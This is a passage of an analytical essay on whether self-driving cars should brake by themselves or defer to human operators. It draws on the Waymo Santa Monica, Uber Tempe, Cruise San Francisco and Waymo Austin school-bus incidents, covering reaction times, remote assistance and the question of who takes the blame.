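4. Acting at once does less harm than carrying on unchanged until the answer comes.

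So the car should act by itself and should not wait for a person.

The crash shows why it matters to brake early, since a quarter of a second makes the difference between an impact at 6 miles per hour and one at 14. If Waymo's figure for the impact speed is right, the crash also supports the claim that the car can respond in time, but only for cars that detect the hazard. A system that doesn't recognise a child as a child won't start braking any sooner than a person would.

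A remote operator would have been far too late in Santa Monica, but might not be in every emergency. Even an operator who was already watching this car, with a finger on a stop button, would have had only 0.12 seconds to see the girl and press it, after the 0.3 seconds taken by the connection. In other emergencies, the outcome can take up to two seconds to settle, and a dedicated watcher on a fast link might respond in about one. The operator might be able to help in those cases, but waiting still has a drawback because the operator's answer comes later than the car's own.

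The argument also gives no reason to exclude the operator altogether. A car can brake and alert a person at the same instant without losing any time, but it must not wait for a reply before braking.

Timing can't support the claim that acting at once does less harm than carrying on, because that depends on what the car does. In Santa Monica the choice was easy because swerving left led towards the queue of cars, swerving right followed the girl in the direction she was running, and braking was better than either. Almost any competent driver would have made the same choice given the time. The crash is therefore little evidence of how well the car chooses when there are several reasonable options, or when the software has misread the scene. Software that mistook a dog-shaped trailer for a live animal on a motorway could slam on the brakes just as promptly, with a lorry close behind.

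The speed argument shows that a remote operator's answer is useless if it comes too late, but it doesn't show that the car's faster decision is right. Anyone who wants to rule out handovers therefore also needs evidence that the car usually chooses well.

Some of that evidence exists for Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The institute discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. It kept those that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, and called Waymo's results encouraging. This is a better outside check than anything available for NIEON, although it covers all driving and doesn't isolate emergencies. It also provides no evidence about other companies' cars,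 since Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

### Whether a careful driver would have gone slower

Braking quickly matters less if the car was already going too fast. NHTSA raised this objection when it opened its investigation, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2026) that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Safety experts made a similar point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), saying that a driver can also avoid crashes by using context, judgement and experience.

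Waymo's comparison doesn't address this objection. Kusano and colleagues designed their tests for the moment after another road user does something surprising. Waymo's claim about Santa Monica concerns a human "in this same situation", which presumably means one already driving at 17 miles per hour, not one who had seen the queue outside the school and slowed down.

The numbers suggest that easing off slightly would have been enough. If the car had started braking at the same distance from the girl and just as hard, it would have stopped short of her from any speed below:

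*√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 miles per hour*

The braking rate cancels out of this formula, so the result doesn't depend on the assumed 8 metres per second squared. Waymo's attentive human would have needed to drive more slowly because of the extra quarter of a second. That driver would have stopped in time at just under 12 miles per hour. A cautious person with those ordinary reactions could have done as well as the car by driving at about 13 miles per hour instead of 17.

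The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a limit of 25 miles per hour, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15. On this reckoning, a car that had kept to 15 for another couple of seconds would not have touched the child. The car may still have obeyed the law, because it could have left the slower stretch at 15 and accelerated gently to 17 before it braked. NHTSA is examining whether it did, among other questions.

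In the car's defence, it was already travelling well below the limit at 17 mph. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that, on preliminary information, the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). The 15.9 mph threshold is also known only in hindsight. If she had stepped out a metre closer to the car, 15 mph would have been too fast as well, and a car driving slowly enough to stop for every child who might appear could hardly move on a street lined with parked vehicles.

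That defence works against the claim that the right speed was obvious. It is weaker against the view that a car should drive noticeably slower past a school at half past eight in the morning, because a lower speed helps wherever the child steps out. NHTSA has therefore asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how it sets speeds in them and how its cars recognise groups of children.

The more important reply for the dispute about handovers, though, is that the objection concerns a decision the car made before the girl appeared. If 17 miles per hour was too fast, asking an agent in Michigan once she was in the road would not have corrected it. People can decide months ahead how fast a car should drive past a school. A city council or a Waymo engineer could set a limit of 12 miles per hour for drop-off times, record who made the decision, and leave the braking to the car.

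## Tempe, 2018: a car that left emergency braking to a person

Nearly eight years before the Waymo car in Santa Monica braked on its own, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a dark road. The car's designers had left emergency braking to the person in the driver's seat, who didn't brake in time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) calls the crash the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

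The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system. It could drive an 11-mile test loop but needed a person on board to catch its mistakes, so "fully autonomous" is a generous description. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez had that job. She sat behind the wheel, so no signal had to cross a network, which if anything should have made this handover easier than a remote one.

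### The last six seconds

The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The speed limit was 45 miles per hour. The car's main sensor for classifying objects was lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | What happened |
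|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object, stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle, stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle, driving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle, stationary | No response |
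| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle, riding along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle, in the car's path | Too late to steer around her; system suppresses braking |
| about 1 | 43 | bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez steers left, which switches the system off |
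| 0.7 after | 37 | – | Vasquez brakes |

The car lost a little speed before the impact only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. The system never correctly predicted her path because its predictions depended partly on the type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Whenever her classification changed, the software also discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

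Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads in this way, and it prepared its operators for this better than it prepared its software. Its training course used motorised dummies as pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves.

### Why Uber held the brakes back

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. When the system detected one, it delayed braking for one second, a step known as *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over in the same second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

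Once the second was up, the software braked to its limit only if this would still prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, as in Tempe, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist. The worry was reasonable, since a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed an unnecessary stop.

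The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to give one system's commands priority over the other's. According to Fortune (2019), Uber disabled automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which fits the worry about false alarms better than the radar problem.

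The suppressed second probably cost less than it seems to have, because of the other limits Uber had set. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed:

*braking = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared*

Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, so full braking at that instant might just have stopped it short of Herzberg. Uber's software could not brake that hard and had to build up the force gradually. Within those limits, a car that started braking at once would still have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. Ending the pause alone would have helped only somewhat, although she might have had time to walk clear if the car had reached her even slightly later.

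Volvo's simulations support that last point. The company tried 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and estimated that its own system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because slowing gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research in Britain reproduced the scene on a test track with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

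The NTSB accepted that a short pause may be reasonable in an experimental system where engineers expect false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined the pause with a decision not to brake just to lessen an impact, and had switched off Volvo's system without replacing all its functions. That left Vasquez as the main safeguard in an emergency.

### A handover without a network

Unlike a remote operator, Vasquez had been in the car for the whole trip. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake.

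Vasquez would also have had time to respond if she had been looking. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was directly ahead in the next lane. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Drivers in urgent takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average, so an attentive Vasquez would probably have avoided the crash or at least made it less severe.

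The lower end of that estimate may even be too strict. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time until impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at a steady speed. When the car left the bend, it was about 74 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop. That left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking, compared with the NTSB's figure of 1.9 seconds.

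Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that a person could see much further than the car's camera recorded. The video seems to support Vasquez's account, since Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but an officer driving the car at 5 miles per hour could make out a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres). The officer presumably knew that someone would be there.

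Herzberg was in view for about four seconds, so a person watching the road did not face a split-second decision. The decision became a split-second one because the system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited another second before sounding an alert.

A remote operator would have had even less time to act. At Waymo's median delay for staff in the United States, a signal takes 0.3 seconds to make the round trip. If the car had alerted a remote operator 0.2 seconds before impact, even an instant command would have arrived after the car hit Herzberg. An operator alerted at the start of the suppression period would have had 0.9 seconds to understand the scene and respond.

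### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The NTSB found that Vasquez's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the three minutes before the crash she looked there 23 times. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She said she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to log events, but its records showed she wasn't using it.

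The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it rarely goes wrong. Researchers have found the effect in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Because people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare, making the software more reliable can make its human monitor more likely to miss one. Improving the software therefore doesn't solve the problem until it no longer needs a monitor.

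Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. An operator who looked away on most of those trips would have seen nothing bad happen, and so would have learned little from them about the danger of looking away.

Other operators had looked away too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained nine. It reviewed the cameras in its cars infrequently, mostly after someone had reported a problem, so the true number may well have been higher. Vasquez had received a performance reward a few months before the crash, but investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed a recording of her before it happened.

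Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars, one to watch the road and the other to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly because a new tablet made logging easier and partly to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The second person had also helped watch the road, and having a colleague in the next seat makes it much harder for an operator to watch a television show.

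Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent too. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that they had dropped the second operator because everything was going so well. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the cars would be for their drivers.

Complacency may not be the whole explanation. Vasquez put her phone in the console before leaving the garage, so her attention didn't simply drift during a dull evening, and the NTSB described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate. Complacency could still have contributed, because someone who has watched the car handle 73 trips may feel safer bringing something to watch.

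Waymo's remote agents have less opportunity to become complacent about a car because they see it only when it requests help. A company that wanted faster answers could assign a person to watch each car continuously, but that would recreate Vasquez's job at a distance. Banning phones and putting supervisors in the control room might help, but a reliable car would still be boring to watch.

### Who took the blame

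The day after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against Vasquez, the backup driver.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, 2019), so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that its conduct fitted no criminal offence.

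Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, since the video probably didn't show the scene accurately.

Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to KTNV, the conviction could become a misdemeanour under the plea agreement if she completed probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

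The NTSB spread responsibility more widely. It doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, had crossed in front of an approaching car.

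### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed a name for this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), when charges against Vasquez were still only a possibility. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, and this protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

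Elish developed the idea from older accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and left the flying to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They misread the situation, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

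In her account, regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. A rule that let cars pass emergencies to operators could have the same effect. A company might show that its car sent the request on time, even if hardly anyone could have responded well.

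Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and seldom to the designers. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the blame went to the manufacturer. The machine's operators had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the public heard of the overdoses only after months of inquiry.

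On the opposing view, Vasquez doesn't belong in this category, because she had plenty of control. The brake pedal worked, and pressing it would have switched the software off at once. Uber had trained her for three weeks, banned phones, and paid her to watch the road because the software was unfinished. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching, and on this view the rarity of emergencies doesn't excuse her for looking away.

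This objection refutes the claim that Vasquez was blameless, and her guilty plea also counts against that claim. But it is a weaker reason to blame her alone. She controlled the brake pedal, but she didn't choose the one-second pause, the missing alert or the empty passenger seat. Uber's managers and engineers made those decisions over months, knowing that people cross roads in unexpected places, and nobody at the company was convicted of a crime for them. The lifeguard's employer would also share the blame if it had halved the number of lifeguards and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching.

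### A person to punish, but no human decision

Uber put Vasquez in the car because its software made mistakes, not so that there would be someone to punish. Even so, the arrangement provided much of what supporters of the accountability argument want, since a trained, identifiable person had final control over emergency braking and a court could hold her to account afterwards.

But Vasquez made no judgement about Herzberg's life until it was too late, because she hadn't seen her. The accountability argument works only if a person given authority over a decision actually makes it. In Tempe, the car continued at 40 miles per hour without anyone deciding that it should, and Vasquez was punished because she had the authority to stop it.

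A defender of handovers could argue that Uber ran this one badly, and the NTSB's findings largely support that. An earlier alert might have made Vasquez look up sooner, but an alert at the start of the suppression period would have left her 1.2 seconds, about half the average response time in urgent experiments. To help much, the alert would have had to come when the system first detected something odd, and operators would soon learn to ignore alerts about every odd object.

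After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also stopped relying on the operators for emergency braking. It turned Volvo's system back on and removed action suppression, so its own software would brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, on a one-mile loop near its self-driving division's Pittsburgh headquarters.

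## San Francisco, 2023: a car that drove on after a collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Whether to brake for her was a split-second decision that no remote operator could have made in time, but once the car had stopped, it could have waited for an operator to decide whether it should move again.

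Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) paid for and published together. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions from them. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is the fuller of his two papers on the crash.

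### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

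The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
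| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 afterwards | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | – | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| by 5 | – | Remote staff connect, on Koopman's timeline |
| 5.8 | – | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

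### Too little time to brake

Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped short of the woman if it had requested braking as soon as she landed in its lane. It took about half a second longer to do so and slowed by only 0.5 miles per hour before it hit her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) connects this delay with the trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding braking for false alarms, which also led to Uber's one-second pause in Tempe.

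The woman was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. With a connection as fast as Waymo's median for staff in the United States, a remote operator would have had 0.48 seconds to see her and react. Exponent estimated that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. No remote command could have prevented the impact, because braking had to start at once.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which would have given a human driver some warning. Exponent estimated that a driver would need two to three seconds to respond to something so unexpected at night, and then more than a second to stop, so a person at the wheel would probably have hit her too. Cruise's remote staff weren't watching, because they connected to a car only when it requested help.

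The software could have made better use of that warning. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own figures. The car needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, and she landed in its lane 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, so if it had braked straight away, it would already have stopped well short of her.

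Driving more slowly would also have helped. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Cruise's staff dismissed the idea that the car should have foreseen what happened next, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that one vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another's lane is quite foreseeable.

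### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software estimated the severity of a collision partly from which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its main distance sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact of this kind, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal one.

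The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before it set off again.

When responding to a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a failure to recognise her as one does not explain why the car drove on. Cruise's design allowed a car that had apparently hit a pedestrian with its side to keep driving without anyone checking where the pedestrian was.

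Her feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent had been fairly forgiving about the braking, but it bluntly criticized the pull-over. It said an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

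### What the remote staff saw

The car requested remote guidance after the collision but did not wait for an answer. Within seconds it sent a three-second video to Cruise's remote centre in Scottsdale, Arizona. Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report describe the clip as low-resolution, with sound. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time the clip appeared on the agents' screens.

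According to Koopman's timeline, staff had live video and audio within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. One agent recalled seeing her "flung onto hood" and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car was already pulling over.

These recollections are weak evidence. A Cruise employee wrote them down more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two agents only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and then one declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Cruise's chief operating officer also wrote in a message the morning after the crash that the car had moved one or two lengths "before RA connection", meaning before remote assistance joined. If that is right, the agents saw the drag only in a recording or not at all.

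The notes indicate that one agent knew the car had hit a person and another knew the car was moving. Koopman's inference that the remote team knew about the dragging almost immediately goes further than the notes support.

In either version of events, nobody in Arizona could have stopped the car from setting off. If an agent had connected after five seconds, responded in the 2.25 seconds typical of urgent takeovers, and sent a stop command over a fast link, the command would have arrived about 7.4 seconds after the impact. By then the car had already been slowing down for a second and a half.

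The remote staff could have been useful after the crash. Emergency crews used the car's voice link to ask them to immobilise the car while the crews freed the woman. Waymo's agent called the emergency services in Santa Monica, but there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did so here. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash.

### When stopping is not safe enough

A car that stops in a live lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Complaints about stranded Cruise cars began almost as soon as the service started in the summer of 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive, and San Francisco's emergency crews had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. Koopman suspects that this criticism led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, although the only reason given in the investigation is to reach a minimal risk condition.

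Cruise's fault categories show that some kinds of stop can be safer than others. A car with a moderate fault was supposed to find a safe place at the side of the road. A car with a more serious fault was supposed to avoid dangerous places, such as junctions, while it slowed down. Only a car that had completely lost its main driving system would stop where it was. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that, in many incidents, first responders had to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand before they could deal with a failing car.

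Even the final stop in San Francisco was harmful, because the car came to rest with a tyre on the woman's legs. That is an argument for finding out where she was before letting the car move.

After a car has hit a person, staying still is usually the better default. It delays traffic, but a remote agent or a firefighter can still decide to move the car a minute later, whereas nobody can undo the injuries from driving over someone. In this case the emergency services arrived within eight minutes. The exceptions are places where staying put is immediately dangerous, such as on a railway crossing or next to a fire.

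Having the car wait for a person would also require very few staff. By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so requests of this kind would not arrive by the hundred, as they can in a power cut. If the connection failed, the car could stay where it was.

Cruise recalled 950 units of the software in November 2023 (recall 23E-086). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) describes the defect as a collision-detection system that could wrongly make the car pull over after a crash. Cruise had already sent an update, meant to keep cars in place when they should not pull over, to its supervised test cars, and it had to update the driverless ones before they returned to service. NHTSA's letter doesn't specify which collisions would still lead to a pull-over, or whether a remote person would have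 to approve it.

Such an approval needs a procedure. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes one for cars that have stopped because of a problem. The remote operator identifies the car, checks whether the problem is gone, and either returns the car to traffic or arranges to have it removed. After a collision with a pedestrian, the operator would also have to establish where the pedestrian is.

### Koopman's remote operator who says yes

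Koopman thinks a car that may have hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves, but he thinks the remote operator could still cause harm. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he imagines that the Cruise car had waited after hitting the woman and requested instructions. In this scenario, an operator in Arizona tells the car it may pull to the side of the road, then ignores the sights and sounds of the woman being dragged until the car shuts itself down 20 feet later. Koopman asks how many people would hold that operator completely blameless.

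Koopman disputes the industry's position that the computer, and not the remote assistant, is responsible for safety because it does the driving. He lists some of the questions that assistants may answer, such as whether a shape in the road is a person or an optical illusion, and whether a car can safely move after a crash. He concludes that companies are "delegating life-and-death driving decisions" to these people. In his view, what matters is whether the operator's decision can harm someone, not whether the operator has a steering wheel.

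This goes further than BSI's test of immediate intervention, because the operator Koopman describes could take five minutes to answer, and that answer could still kill someone.

A reader commenting on the essay objected that the car could keep its own collision avoidance switched on, so that it would still brake for anybody in the way even if the operator permitted an unusual manoeuvre. This would guard against many mistakes, and it resembles the companies' assurance to Senator Markey that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It would not have helped here, because the software had lost track of the woman and detected no problem with driving forward, so it would have had no basis for rejecting the operator's answer. On this question, at least, Koopman seems right that the answer is a life-and-death decision.

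Getting a correct answer from a remote person is the harder problem. Remote agents sometimes make mistakes, as with a school bus in Austin. According to Koopman, another Waymo car ran a red light in January 2024 on a remote operator's incorrect command, and a moped rider then fell.

A remote operator looking for the woman would have had a few camera views of a dark street, none of which showed the area underneath the car. The day after the crash, a Cruise vice-president watched the full 45-second video with an adviser to the mayor. It played twice over a poor connection, and she said afterwards that she hadn't noticed the dragging. Later that day, police, fire and transport officials watched the same video without technical problems and immediately saw that the car had moved with the woman underneath. People can apparently spot this, but only if the picture is good enough, and the first clip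 to reach Arizona was three seconds long and low-resolution.

Cruise's staff also misjudged the crash when they had more time. The incident team first classed it as minor and took about two hours to upgrade it to a major collision with injury.

But an operator could have correctly kept the car where it was without finding the woman. Seeing her flung onto the bonnet, hearing the bumps and then losing sight of her would have been reason enough. A poor view makes it risky to let the car move, and an operator can refuse simply because they are unsure. A company could therefore instruct its agents to refuse permission unless they can see where the injured person is. After the girl in Santa Monica had walked to the kerb, the Waymo car followed remote directions to move.

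Such a rule would work only if agents could say no without being penalised. Koopman describes an imaginary call centre in which a badly paid worker approves a dangerous move because a timer is running and slow workers are reprimanded. A company that judged its agents by how fast they cleared a lane would recreate the pressure that may have led Cruise to program the pull-over.

Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its computer accepts bad advice, unless a qualified human driver has taken full control. He warns that making remote assistants answer for their advice would create another moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the system's failure. He still wants assistants to hold driving licences and work where the law can be enforced against them, and he wants companies to record who gave each answer.

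### What the authorities acted on

Some of the consequences for Cruise concerned how the car drove. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation that covered this crash and three other events involving pedestrians, and the recall followed.

By the morning after the collision, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff played the video and waited for questions without mentioning the dragging, and in three of those meetings a bad internet connection probably disrupted the video. The company also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happens after a crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but the firm had interviewed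 only Cruise's side.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the order was based partly on its failure to disclose the dragging. Koopman thinks the regulators were reacting more to feeling duped than to the crash. Cruise's chief legal officer, however, wrote in an internal message that the DMV's main concern was that the car hadn't distinguished a person underneath it from an object.

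In December, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, ordered Cruise to explain why it shouldn't be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its employees. It reportedly agreed to pay the injured woman $8 million to $12 million.

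The criminal case ended in November 2024, when Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and the Justice Department deferred prosecution in return for a fine. The offence was the false report, not the design that let a car drive on after hitting a pedestrian. Koopman could not say who had approved that design, and wrote only that "someone had made a decision".

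## Austin, 2025 and 2026: remote people who gave a wrong answer or hit an obstacle

In Koopman's hypothetical scenario, a remote operator lets a car make a dangerous move. Something similar happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, when a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars themselves, and while doing so they have hit a fence, a barricade and three other obstacles in Austin and two other Texas cities. Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, and none of the remote workers faced a split-second decision. The cases are therefore evidence of how well remote workers decide when they have time to look.

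### The question on East Oltorf Street

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that fold out from the driver's side, extended. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus showing these signals.

An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car moved, and one passed behind it. There was no crash.

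The agent had little need to hurry. The car was standing still on a dry road in daylight, with no passenger inside, and waiting there until the bus left would have caused very little inconvenience. The NTSB gives the order of events but no times, so outsiders can't tell how long the agent looked at the picture before answering.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures its agents by "correctness and handling time", which gives them a reason to be quick. Markey's office released all seven companies' replies in one file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo also decertifies an agent immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which is a reason to be careful. This arrangement may resemble Koopman's call centre with a timer, but there is no evidence that time pressure produced the wrong answer.

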